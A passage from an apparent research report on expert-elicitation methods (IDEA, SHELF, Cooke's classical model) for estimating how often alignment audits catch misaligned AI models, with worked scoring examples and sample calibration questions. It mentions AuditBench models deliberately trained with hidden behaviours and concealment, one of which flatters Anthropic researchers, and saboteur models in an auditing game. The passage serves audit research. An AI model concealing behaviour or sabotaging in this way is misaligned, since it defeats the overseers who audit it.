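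The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private judgments and a discussion, but the experts then try to agree on one probability distribution for the group. If they can't, recent versions of SHELF average their differing opinions. An agreed distribution can go straight into a risk model, whereas an analyst has to fit a curve to the answers from IDEA. But SHELF's final distribution is only for the group as a whole, so organisers could not, for example, recalculate it to exclude one company's staff.

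Hanea and colleagues describe a preliminary test of SHELF with three experts, in which the group's judgment was better than any of the initial estimates. They know of no experiment large enough to establish whether SHELF, IDEA or Cooke's classical model gives the best results. For audits, the case for IDEA depends on the kind of disagreement the organisers expect. Experts may disagree about whether results on planted faults carry over to natural ones, and an afternoon's discussion is unlikely to settle that. If they had to agree on a distribution, they would probably compromise, and the result would not show why they disagreed.

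### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI ran its IDEA panel for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It had built nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. The panel estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, SaferAI used estimates from language models playing the part of experts.

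SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance that a given step succeeds. For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI ability, each tied to a benchmark task. A full set was therefore 50 estimates per expert, and each estimate included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and written reasons. The experts made their first estimates alone, met in an online workshop, and then estimated again. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting events, ran the workshop and questioned the experts' reasoning. Murray and colleagues put the experts' commitment at up to a month of part-time work for one risk model.

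To reduce the workload, SaferAI did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. This makes sense for attacks, because raising the success rate of such a step to 100% would increase the chance of a successful attack by at most 18%. It would be a mistake for audits, because raising the detection probability from 0.85 to 0.99 would cut the share of misaligned models that the audit misses from 15% to 1%.

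SaferAI checked the experts' answers for consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the true values of its factors. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has some reason to give a wider range. SaferAI calculated how strongly each expert's ranges followed this pattern, and the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The width of some experts' ranges therefore hardly reflected how unusual their estimates were. This doesn't show that those experts were wrong, because a dissenter may have good reasons for confidence.

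Individual answers showed clearer problems. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline figure. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. Experts on an audit panel could make similar errors, for example by giving identical answers for audits with and without interpretability. The facilitator should ask whether such an answer is deliberate, since an expert may think interpretability adds nothing.

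The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. SaferAI notes that this may only be because probabilities can't exceed 1. Answers of 0.90 and 0.99 for an audit's detection probability would look close on a graph, so the analyst could show the disagreement by also plotting the share of models that each expert expects the audit to miss.

### What a panel on audits would cost

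Even a modest set of audit questions would be about half as long as SaferAI's. Suppose the risk model includes three kinds of misaligned model as well as sound ones, and the organisers want to compare audits with and without interpretability. Four kinds of model and two kinds of audit make eight questions, and asking each at three levels of model capability makes 24. With four numbers per question and two rounds, each expert would provide 192 numbers, along with reasons for them and answers to any test questions.

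If experts answer about 20 questions a day, 24 questions would take them two days in each round. In the experience of Hemming and colleagues, preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and collecting the estimates takes another two to six weeks. The reef study took five weeks and needed little more than a conference call, email and electronic forms. An audit panel would therefore mainly require the experts' time.

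The experts would also be hard to find. At SaferAI's acceptance rate, filling ten places would take about 48 invitations. If panellists then dropped out at the same rate as in the reef study, where 18 of 76 left between the rounds, organisers would have to invite more than 60 people and start with about 13 to finish with ten. There may not be 60 suitable people who have worked on an alignment audit or built models to test one. Hemming and colleagues suggest dividing a long list of questions among several groups, but that requires even more experts.

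A panel of ten with two people of each kind would also be vulnerable to dropouts. Ten people are enough for a stable average, but if one of the two builders of deliberately misaligned models left, only the other would have direct experience of making faults hard to find. Codenames would protect anonymity less than usual, because interpretability researchers know each other's published views and could often guess who had given the lowest estimate. Some panellists might then hesitate to give a figure that would embarrass their employer.

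The estimates could also go out of date quickly. Preparation and elicitation might take more than five months, and a new version of one auditing tool can change the results considerably, as happened with honesty steering. Keeping the panel together and repeating only the affected questions would take less work than starting again.

If organisers can't ask all 24 questions, they should shorten the list before they shrink the panel or drop the second round. Hanea and colleagues warn that a single outlier can distort the average of a group smaller than five, and without a second round, experts can't correct misreadings that the discussion reveals. Asking about one level of capability instead of three would leave eight questions, few enough for each round to take a single day.

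## Cooke's classical model

The IDEA protocol ends with an average in which every panellist counts equally. That is reasonable if nobody knows which panellists judge uncertainty well, and in the reef study neither experience nor reputation showed who did. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the panellists. In his classical model, set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, experts answer both the target questions and calibration questions whose true answers the organisers know or soon will. The better an expert does on the calibration questions, the more their answers to the target questions count.

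Analysts have used the method for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and sea-level rise. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recounts how it also supported decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Cooke wanted the people who need the answer to commit to the method in advance. *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis* (Hanea, Nane and colleagues, 2021) lists the four conditions he set for this: reviewers must be able to inspect all the data, the organisers must check the experts' assessments against reality, the method must encourage honest answers, and nobody may prejudge the experts. The last condition suits a panel on audits because an employee of an AI company and a sceptic of interpretability would start as equals, and only their test results would separate them.

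### Three numbers for each question

For each question, an expert gives three quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5% quantile, a 50% chance of being below the 50% quantile (the median), and a 95% chance of being below the 95% quantile. For example, an expert who answers the sample question about 100 misaligned models with 20, 50 and 80 thinks there is a 90% chance that the auditors would flag between 20 and 80 of the models.

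An IDEA panel could supply these quantiles if the organisers defined the best guess as a median and rescaled each expert's range to a 90% credible interval. But the scores would then depend on the rescaling rule as well as the expert's judgment, so it is better to ask for the quantiles directly.

### Statistical accuracy

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall into these bins with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* calibration questions, the analyst counts how many truths fell into each bin and divides by *N* to get the observed shares *s*. The mismatch between the two is

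*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. *D* would be 0 if the shares matched exactly.

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, *D* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability, calculated from this distribution, that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. A score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

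Two invented experts each answer ten calibration questions. The true values fall into Expert A's four bins with counts of (1, 4, 4, 1). The two outer bins each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the two inner bins each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The sum is 0.044, so *D* is 0.89 and statistical accuracy is 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten questions, because the ideal counts are 0.5 and 4.5 and actual counts must be whole numbers.

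Expert B gives much narrower ranges, and the counts of true values in the four intervals are (3, 2, 2, 3). Six of the ten true values lie outside B's 90% ranges, when B should have expected one. *D* is 15.0 and B's statistical accuracy is 0.0018.

An expert who consistently guesses too low or too high also gets a low score. Suppose the counts are (0, 0, 9, 1). The 90% ranges contain nine of the ten truths, as they should, but every truth lies above the expert's median, so statistical accuracy is only 0.003. On a panel about audits, such an expert might habitually underrate auditors.

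### Information

To take account of how wide the ranges are, the classical model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. To calculate it, the analyst turns the three quantiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. This assumes as little as possible beyond what the expert said. The analyst then compares it with a background distribution, which is usually uniform over the whole range of possible values. With a uniform background, the information in one answer is

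*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

where *r* is the share of the whole range that each bin covers. The information score is the average over the calibration questions.

Suppose every question asks for a share between 0 and 1, and expert A's typical quantiles are (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). The bins cover 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 of the range, so *I* = 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.3) = 0.23. Expert B's typical quantiles are (0.55, 0.60, 0.65). B's two inner bins each cover only 0.05 of the range but hold 45% of the probability, so *I* is 1.76, nearly eight times A's score. The information score doesn't depend on the true answers, so experts can raise it by giving narrower ranges.

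The score depends on the range the analyst chooses. The usual rule takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the truth, if known, then extends it at both ends, commonly by 10%. If A and B were the whole panel and the truth lay between 0.2 and 0.8, the range would run from 0.14 to 0.86. B's information would fall only to 1.47, but A's would fall to 0.02, because A's quantiles would nearly fill the range. For a detection probability, the natural limits of 0 and 1 are a better choice. But *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to the paper by Cooke and colleagues, warns that a large extension makes all experts look informative and hides the differences between them.

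### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their accuracy is below a cut-off. The table shows the two invented experts before any cut-off is applied.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Truths in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.76 |
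| Product | 0.187 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight | 98.3% | 1.7% |

A outweighs B by about 59 to 1, because B's information score is eight times A's but A's accuracy score is about 460 times B's. Cooke designed the scores to behave this way. In the supplement to *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2016) calls information a "slow" score, because large changes in an expert's answers alter it only modestly, whereas accuracy is very "fast". Accuracy therefore dominates the weights, and information mostly separates experts who are about equally accurate. The ratio still depends on the choice of range, and with the range of 0.14 to 0.86 it would be less than 6 to 1.

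Cooke includes the cut-off because it makes the weight a strictly proper scoring rule in the long run, which means that experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not fix the level of the cut-off. Analysts often use 0.05, as Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) note in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. That level would exclude expert B.

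Analysts can also search for the best cut-off. They first combine all the experts' judgments and score the combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. Then they drop the least accurate expert, recalculate the weights and score the new combination. They repeat this until one expert remains, and keep the combination with the highest product of accuracy and information.

Cooke reports that on real data, the weights that maximise that product directly generally do not reflect how well each expert did. Such weights might also tempt experts to slant their answers. Even with Cooke's restriction, optimisation often drops experts with good scores because a few others already provide the same information. Cooke insists that this isn't a rejection, since the analyst can still use the dropped experts to test how much the result depends on those who remain.

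### The combined distribution

For each target question, the analyst multiplies each expert's distribution by that expert's share of the weight and adds the results. The table compares the combined distributions that would result if A and B each answered a question about detection probability with their typical quantiles.

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
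| Expert B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Equal weights | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Performance weights | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The two combinations differ more than they appear to. The chance that the detection probability lies between 0.55 and 0.65 is 53% with equal weights and 16% with performance weights. The equal-weight figure is higher because half of that distribution comes from an expert who is nearly certain that the probability is in this range.

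These are global weights, which use each expert's average information and so stay the same for every question. Analysts can instead use item weights, which depend on how informative the expert is on the question at hand. With item weights, experts can reduce their influence on a question they know little about by giving a wide range, as a behavioural auditor might when asked about interpretability alone. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* cites anecdotal evidence that item weights become the better choice as experts receive more training in probability.

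### The record of past panels

Cooke and colleagues collected the 49 studies that had used the classical model since 2006. The studies cover subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Their 530 experts answered a total of 580 calibration questions from their own fields. Nane and Cooke (2024) report in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that experts answered between 7 and 21 questions in each study, and that 21 studies used ten.

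Only 140 of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, whereas about 500 should have if all were perfectly calibrated. The best expert on a panel generally scored at least 10,000 times higher than the worst, and most panels had one or two experts above the 0.05 threshold. Equal weighting gives these experts the same weight as colleagues whose ranges nearly always miss the true value.

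The simplest way to compare performance weighting with equal weighting is to score both on the calibration questions that set the performance weights. Performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations had statistical accuracy scores below 0.05 in roughly the same number of studies. The performance-weighted combinations tended to be more accurate, and their advantage grew when the analysts also counted information. This is weak evidence because performance weighting gives the most weight to experts who did well on those same questions.

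Cross-validation avoids the problem by calculating weights from some of the questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke and colleagues used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and the researchers averaged the results over all 45. Performance weighting had the higher product of accuracy and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be less than one in five million. The product was 1.63 times as high on average, using a geometric mean.

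Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower distributions rather than better calibration. On the held-out questions, its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average, so performance weighting gained precision and lost a little reliability. That is a good trade for most risk models, but less attractive to a decision-maker whose main fear is false confidence in an audit.

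The benefit also depended heavily on the panel's best member. The average ratio was 2.1 in studies where that person's accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others. Organisers of a panel on audits could not know beforehand whether their best member's accuracy would be above 0.5.

### How much smaller the errors were

Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's median was from the true value. For comparison, they averaged the experts' medians, which is what most people would do with a set of best guesses. The error of this average was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median.

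The baseline's error is 1.65 times the performance-weighted error, so performance weighting reduces error by 39% (1 − 1/1.65). The corresponding reduction for equal weighting is 32%. The paper incorrectly reports these reductions as 65% and 46%, which are the percentages by which the baseline's error exceeds each weighted error.

Most of the improvement did not come from testing the experts. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives 1.13, so performance weighting reduced the error by only about 12% compared with an equally weighted combination of the same distributions. An earlier version of the paper, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), implies a reduction of about 18%. Performance weighting put 94 of 569 forecasts within 10% of the truth, compared with 81 for equal weighting.

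Combining whole distributions helps so much because a few extreme medians can pull an average far from the true value. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026) finds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in expert point forecasts are often extreme, and shows with simulated data that averages of such values may never converge.

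Estimates of a detection probability can't be this extreme, so the 32% and 39% reductions are probably too optimistic for a panel on audits. The researchers also appear to have measured these errors on the same questions they used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. This bias may be small, because experts gain weight for well-judged ranges rather than for medians close to the truth.

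### Too few questions

Ten questions are very few for judging an expert. If one true value had fallen below expert A's 5% quantile instead of just above it, the counts would have been (2, 3, 4, 1) and A's accuracy would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Equally good experts can also score very differently by luck, because the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Each such expert has about a 5% chance of scoring below a cut-off of 0.05. If two of them are equally informative, there is about a 25% chance that one will get at least four times the other's weight.

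The chi-square curve is also only an approximation, and Nane and Cooke concede that it is "not very good" for a small number of questions. They reply that it can detect large differences between experts, which panels usually have. For the two invented experts, adding up the exact probabilities of all possible counts gives 1.00 for A instead of 0.83, and 0.0015 for B instead of 0.0018. A would then outweigh B by about 89 to 1 instead of 59 to 1, so A would still get almost all the weight.

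Rongen and colleagues checked whether the case for performance weighting depends on this score. They calculated weights for the same 49 studies with five measures of statistical accuracy, then judged each set of weights by the other measures. Performance weighting was more accurate than equal weighting by four of the five measures, including the chi-square score. The exception was the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the true value. Rongen and colleagues give its result less credence because it misses important biases. Nane and Cooke found that it was insensitive to location bias, which is consistently guessing too low or too high.

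Ten questions are therefore enough to identify a weak expert like B, but not to rank several good experts. If four panellists all score above 0.2, the organisers have little reason to treat the highest scorer as the best.

### Questions that overlap

The accuracy score treats the calibration questions as independent, which they may not be. For example, the answers to ten questions might all depend on how well a new auditing tool works. If the tool works better than expected, all ten true answers could fall in the same bin. Even an expert with perfectly calibrated beliefs would then score no more than about 0.001.

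Cooke answers that independence is something whoever commissioned the study requires, not an assumption about what the experts believe. If an expert learned after three questions that all three true values lay outside their ranges, and widened the remaining ranges, their answers would not be independent. But the organisers want experts whose ranges are wide enough without that feedback. This is a fair reply about experts who learn as they go, but it doesn't help with the ten questions that depend on one tool, because the true answers to those questions are correlated.

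Cooke and colleagues cite work by Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow, who studied panels from before 2006 and found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors across questions. This offers some reassurance, but those questions came from established fields with many sources of data. Organisers of a panel on audits might have to take several questions from a single benchmark.

An analyst could allow for this by replacing *N* in the formula with a smaller effective number of questions. If A's and B's ten questions were worth five independent ones, A's accuracy would rise to 0.93 and B's to 0.057. B would just pass the usual cut-off, and A would outweigh B by 2 to 1 instead of 59 to 1. When organisers can't tell how much their questions overlap, they should calculate the weights with several effective numbers and check whether the combined distribution changes much.

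### Testing the method on its own data

Early critics objected that the classical model's supporters had tested it on the same questions that set the weights. *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, 2021) describes the most thorough critique, which the decision analyst Robert Clemen published in 2008. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, calculated weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about one time in five, so this was not good evidence that performance weighting was better.

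Marti and colleagues reply that Clemen did not choose his 14 studies at random or justify the choice, and that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weighting. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, the expert's score on the remaining questions goes up, so the expert gets extra weight on the removed question. Removing two questions out of ten may not eliminate this bias, but performance weighting still won in 42 of the 49 later studies.

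In 2014, between those two tests, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the questions and found that performance weighting did better. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* shows their results for 62 studies. Cooke or one of his regular co-authors took part in nearly all of this work, so more tests by outsiders would be welcome, and anyone can run them because Cooke has published the data.

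A method that does better on average can still give unstable weights on a particular panel. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 subsets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one subset, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Changing which three questions were left out could therefore move all the weight from one expert to another. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method and not any specific set of weights.

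This is a serious problem for a single panel on audits. If one interpretability researcher receives all the weight, the final distribution will reflect only that person's views on every dispute the organisers tried to represent. The organisers should publish the equally weighted distribution next to the performance-weighted one, and repeat the calculation leaving out one calibration question at a time.

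### Whether differences between experts are real

Equal weighting would make sense if the differences between experts' scores were mostly noise. An expert might score well because they happened to know more about a few of the questions, or badly because they lost concentration on some. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke call this the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it by randomly shuffling answers among the experts in each panel.

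Suppose a panel has 15 experts and ten calibration questions. The researchers create a scrambled expert by choosing an expert at random for each question and taking that expert's answer. They create more scrambled experts from the remaining answers until every answer has been used once. The scrambled panel contains the same answers as the real one, but each person's answers are no longer grouped together. If scores are noise, real panels should look like scrambled ones. If some people are consistently better than others, real panels should have more extreme scores and higher average accuracy than scrambled ones.

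Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel had a higher average accuracy than at least half of its scrambled versions in 42 studies, when chance would give about 25. It beat 95% of them in 20 studies, when chance would give two or three. They estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Real panels tended to differ more from their scrambled versions in studies with more calibration questions.

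The evidence is less consistent in smaller sets of studies. Marti and colleagues separately analysed 17 studies in which experts gave five quantiles instead of three. The real panels again had higher average accuracy than chance would explain, but neither the spread of their scores nor their best expert's score differed significantly from those of the scrambled panels.

For the 2018 ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke recorded where each truth fell in each expert's distribution, from 0 for far below the expert's range to 1 for far above it. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. The 2% figure is weak support for the doubters because it compares experts by their average position, which is a poor measure of calibration. An overconfident expert with half the truths at 0.02 and half at 0.98 has the same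 average as a well-calibrated one. The 55% figure is evidence that the experts tended to err in the same direction on the same question, which no weighting of those experts can fully correct.

Scrambling rules out noise that varies from one question to the next. It can't distinguish lasting skill from a bad day, because an expert who was tired throughout would do badly on every question, and scrambling would spread those answers across the panel. This hardly matters if the experts answer the target questions in the same session, since tiredness would affect those answers too, but it matters more if organisers want to reuse the weights months later.

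Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that, if equal weighting were at least as good as performance weighting, the random expert hypothesis would have to be true, so rejecting the hypothesis shows that performance weighting is better. That doesn't follow, because experts may differ in skill while ten questions measure the differences so poorly that equal weights still do better. Cross-validation tests whether the weights are good enough to help, so the case for performance weighting rests more on the 42 wins out of 49 than on the scrambling.

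In the scrambling results, the lowest scores on real panels were even harder to explain by chance than the highest. A panel on audits could therefore exclude the experts with very low accuracy and weight the rest equally. This would remove someone like B without basing the whole estimate on whoever scored best on ten questions.

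## Calibration questions for judgments about audits

The organisers need questions about audits whose answers they can check, so that they can exclude weak experts or give more weight to strong ones. The target question has no known answer, so these calibration questions have to be about related topics. Researchers know little about what makes a good calibration question, as Hanea and colleagues concede, but practitioners have some working rules.

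### What a calibration question needs

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sorts calibration questions by subject and timing. A question can be on the target question's subject or a neighbouring subject, and its answer can already exist or arrive after the experts have replied. The best questions are on the same subject and have answers that arrive later. In one example, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. Its calibration questions are about the percentages in 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization is due to publish that December. Nobody on the panel can know those figures yet, and estimating them takes much the same knowledge as estimating the figure for 2030.

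Audits are more like another of their examples, in which experts judged how a parasite would affect a species of oyster. There were no data on this new combination, so the calibration questions covered the same parasite in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Organisers of a panel on audits could similarly ask how often an interpretability tool finds planted faults, and how often some other method finds faults that arose by accident.

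Calibration questions should also have the same format as the target question. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of estimate carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. If the target question asks for the 5% quantile, median and 95% quantile of a share of models, the calibration questions should too.

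In *How to conduct a classical model study*, Colson (2016) warns against questions that experts could answer with an almanac or a search engine. A good question makes them weigh several uncertainties at once, as the target question does. One *AuditBench* model, for example, flatters researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, so ordinary chat tends to miss the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how a black-box tool exposed it by having the model write messages as if it were a user. Some of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the model flattered them when the tool sent it their messages. To predict how often this would work, an expert must judge whether the tool would bring up the trigger and whether the auditing agent would notice the change in tone.

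Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, regardless of the number of target questions, and Colson advises at least ten. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for workshops that last a day or more and have no more than 35 target questions. They base this on experience rather than experiments, but a calculation in Cooke's *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013) supports using more than ten. Cooke considers a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With five questions, this expert has a 36% chance of scoring below the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical accuracy. With ten, the chance is only 54%. The same expert would outscore a perfectly calibrated colleague 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. The overconfident expert's average score does not fall below the cut-off until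 there are 17 questions.

Fifteen calibration questions and eight target questions, the shortest useful list, would make 23, slightly more than experts can comfortably answer in a day. Hanea and Nane mention that some organisers mix the two kinds at random so that tired experts don't answer all of one kind last. Mixing also makes the calibration questions harder for experts to recognise, provided the answers are not yet known.

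### Where the answers could come from

A developer that has run an auditing game could share the results with the organisers before publishing them. The results would make calibration questions very close to the target, but some of the best-informed panellists might work for that developer and have to skip those questions because they already know the answers. The organisers could then score everyone as if they had answered only as many questions as the person who answered fewest. Hanea and Nane recommend this adjustment for comparing studies of different lengths.

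Most games are also too small for experts to give quantiles for a share. Hanea and Nane give the example of ten healthy coral reefs. An expert whose median is one diseased reef can only give zero as the 5% quantile, which would imply a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A game with three misaligned models has the same problem. Organisers should look for results based on many audits, which in practice are usually automated.

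*AuditBench* is the most convenient source, because its makers have released the models, the agent and the evaluation framework. The organisers could choose the questions they most needed, then run the benchmark with a new tool or a more capable agent after the panel had answered, so that nobody could have seen the results. They could also rebuild the benchmark on a new model, as Sheshadri and colleagues have already done with Qwen3-32B, a smaller model than the Llama they mainly used. Another replication would test whether experts can predict how well a result carries over from one model to another, which is close to what the target question asks them to judge.

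Real audits due to finish soon are of limited use as calibration questions. When a developer audits a new model before release, nobody knows for certain whether the model is misaligned, so the outcome can't show whether the audit was right. Experts could still predict what the auditors will report, such as the share of test transcripts that an automated auditor will score as concerning. Those predictions would test how well the experts know auditors' usual behavior, which bears more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection probability.

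Questions about future results also delay the performance weights, because the organisers can't calculate them until the results arrive. If a replication takes four months, some target estimates may be out of date by then. Asking about a mixture of unpublished results and quick new runs on an existing benchmark would avoid most of this delay.

### Three sample questions

These questions are illustrative. Real ones would come with a full description of the models, tools and scoring.

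> 1. After you have answered, we will give the *AuditBench* agent a new interpretability tool. The agent will audit the 14 Llama models trained with conversations and the stricter concealment method, 16 times each. In what percentage of the 224 audits will it identify the hidden behaviour?
> 2. A developer has run its automated audit 20 times on each of 12 sound models with harmless odd habits, and has not published the results. In what percentage of the 240 audits did the report recommend delaying release?
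> 3. We will rebuild *AuditBench* on a newer model with public weights. By how many percentage points will the agent's average success rate with interpretability tools exceed its rate with chat alone? A negative number means you expect the tools to lower the rate.

The questions cover detection, false alarms and the gain from interpretability. An expert might answer as follows.

| Question | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
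|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden behaviours identified (%) | 10 | 22 | 45 |
| 2. Sound models flagged (%) | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| 3. Gain from interpretability (points) | −5 | 3 | 14 |

Suppose the answer to the first question is 31%. This lies between the expert's median and 95% quantile, so it adds one to the third of the four bins that determine statistical accuracy. On a background range of 0 to 100%, the expert's answer has an information score of 0.74. A colleague who answered 5, 30 and 80 would also have the truth in the third bin, but with an information score of only 0.15, so the first expert was about five times as informative on this question. Their calibration also depends on which bins the answers to the other questions fall in.

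The first question covers 224 audits because a result based on only a few would depend too much on luck. Suppose it asked about one model and one tool, with 16 audits and a long-run success rate of 50%. The agent would succeed in 5 to 11 audits about 92% of the time, so the recorded rate could easily be as low as 31% or as high as 69%. Experts would have to widen their ranges to allow for this, even though the target question asks for a long-run share, which this kind of luck doesn't affect.

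### Why published results spoil

Most suitable panellists will have read about *AuditBench*, and many will remember that three of the four teams succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 game. A question about either would partly test their memory. An expert who remembered a published success rate to within about three percentage points could give a range six points wide, which would have an information score of about 2.2. That is three times the score of the expert in the table, so the expert who remembered the rate would get three times the weight if the two were equally accurate.

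Remembering the answers perfectly could instead lower an expert's score. The usual scoring rule puts a true value that equals the expert's median in the bin just below it. If an expert recalled ten answers exactly and gave each one as the median, all ten would fall in the same bin and the expert's statistical accuracy would be only about 0.001.

The IDEA protocol makes this problem worse, because experts can look things up before they answer. Experts can safely take home questions about future results, but for questions whose answers already exist, Hanea and Nane want each expert to work with the facilitator, by video call if necessary. They also warn organisers to keep the answers out of the briefing documents. An evidence pack on audits could easily break this rule by quoting the answer to one of the questions.

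Even an unpublished result can be used as a calibration question only once for each panel. Similarly, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a human auditor can't play the same *auditing game* repeatedly, which limits the use of these games for testing auditors. If the organisers reconvene the panel a year later to update its estimates, they will need new questions to test whether its members are still well calibrated.

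### Why one benchmark is not enough

*AuditBench* has 56 Llama models and 13 tool configurations, which make 728 pairs. If organisers reran the benchmark and took all 15 questions from it, the results would be closely related, because the models share a base model, the same agent audits them all, and there are only four combinations of training methods. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the stricter concealment training made models harder to audit across behaviours and tools. An expert who failed to foresee this would probably overestimate success in many of the 364 pairs that use that training.

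The formula for experts with correlated errors gives a rough estimate of how much less informative the questions are when their errors are correlated. If the errors on any two of the 15 questions had a correlation of 0.3, the questions would be worth about three independent ones, which is hardly enough to distinguish a careful expert from a reckless one.

It would be better to take only three or four questions from *AuditBench*, each with a different tool and training method, and draw the rest from other sources, such as games from several developers, runs on sound models and experiments with monitoring systems. Some questions could be about the test models instead of the audits. For example, before their concealment training, the *AuditBench* models trained with documents admitted their hidden behaviour in about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained with conversations.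 An expert who could predict such a difference for a new set of models would know something useful about how planted faults behave. But the behaviour of test models is a neighbouring subject to the performance of audits, and Hanea and Nane say researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate between neighbouring subjects.

### Judging a model and judging a method

An auditor who examines a model and gives a 90% chance that it is misaligned is judging one case, while a panellist who estimates that auditors would flag 60 of 100 misaligned models is judging a method. The panellist's task requires knowing how other auditors perform under a deadline, including how often they overlook evidence. An unusually good auditor might overestimate the detection rate by assuming that others would notice the same evidence. A reliability specialist who has never audited a language model might estimate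 it well.

Success in auditing games is therefore a poor substitute for calibration questions about rates, and it is also hard to establish. In the game run by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor correctly gave each of three saboteurs a probability above 97% of being one. If the verdicts were independent, someone whose 97% credences were perfectly calibrated would be right all three times with a probability of 91%. For someone who said 97% but was right only 80% of the time, the probability would be 51%. So the result is less than twice as likely under perfect calibration as under this overconfidence.

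The other two verdicts add little evidence about whether the auditor was calibrated. The auditor gave each sound model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, but that could mean a credence of 45%, which would be almost as compatible with a saboteur as with a sound model. All five models were also variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the verdicts are less informative than verdicts on five unrelated models would be.

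A run of correct verdicts must reach 14 before an auditor who is right 80% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of matching it, and 29 for an auditor who is right 90% of the time. Even an auditor who is right 97% of the time would have only a 41% chance of getting all 29 right. Hanea and Nane note that scoring experts takes many more yes-or-no questions than questions about quantities, and they advise against mixing the two kinds in one elicitation. The organisers should use auditors' records to decide whom to invite, and questions about success rates to decide how much weight to give each auditor.

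### Whether good scores carry over to the target question

Performance weighting is useful only if experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the target questions. Testing this directly requires knowing the true answers to the target questions. Hanea and colleagues say such tests are very rare, and Cooke explains that most target quantities can't be observed in time to help with the decision.

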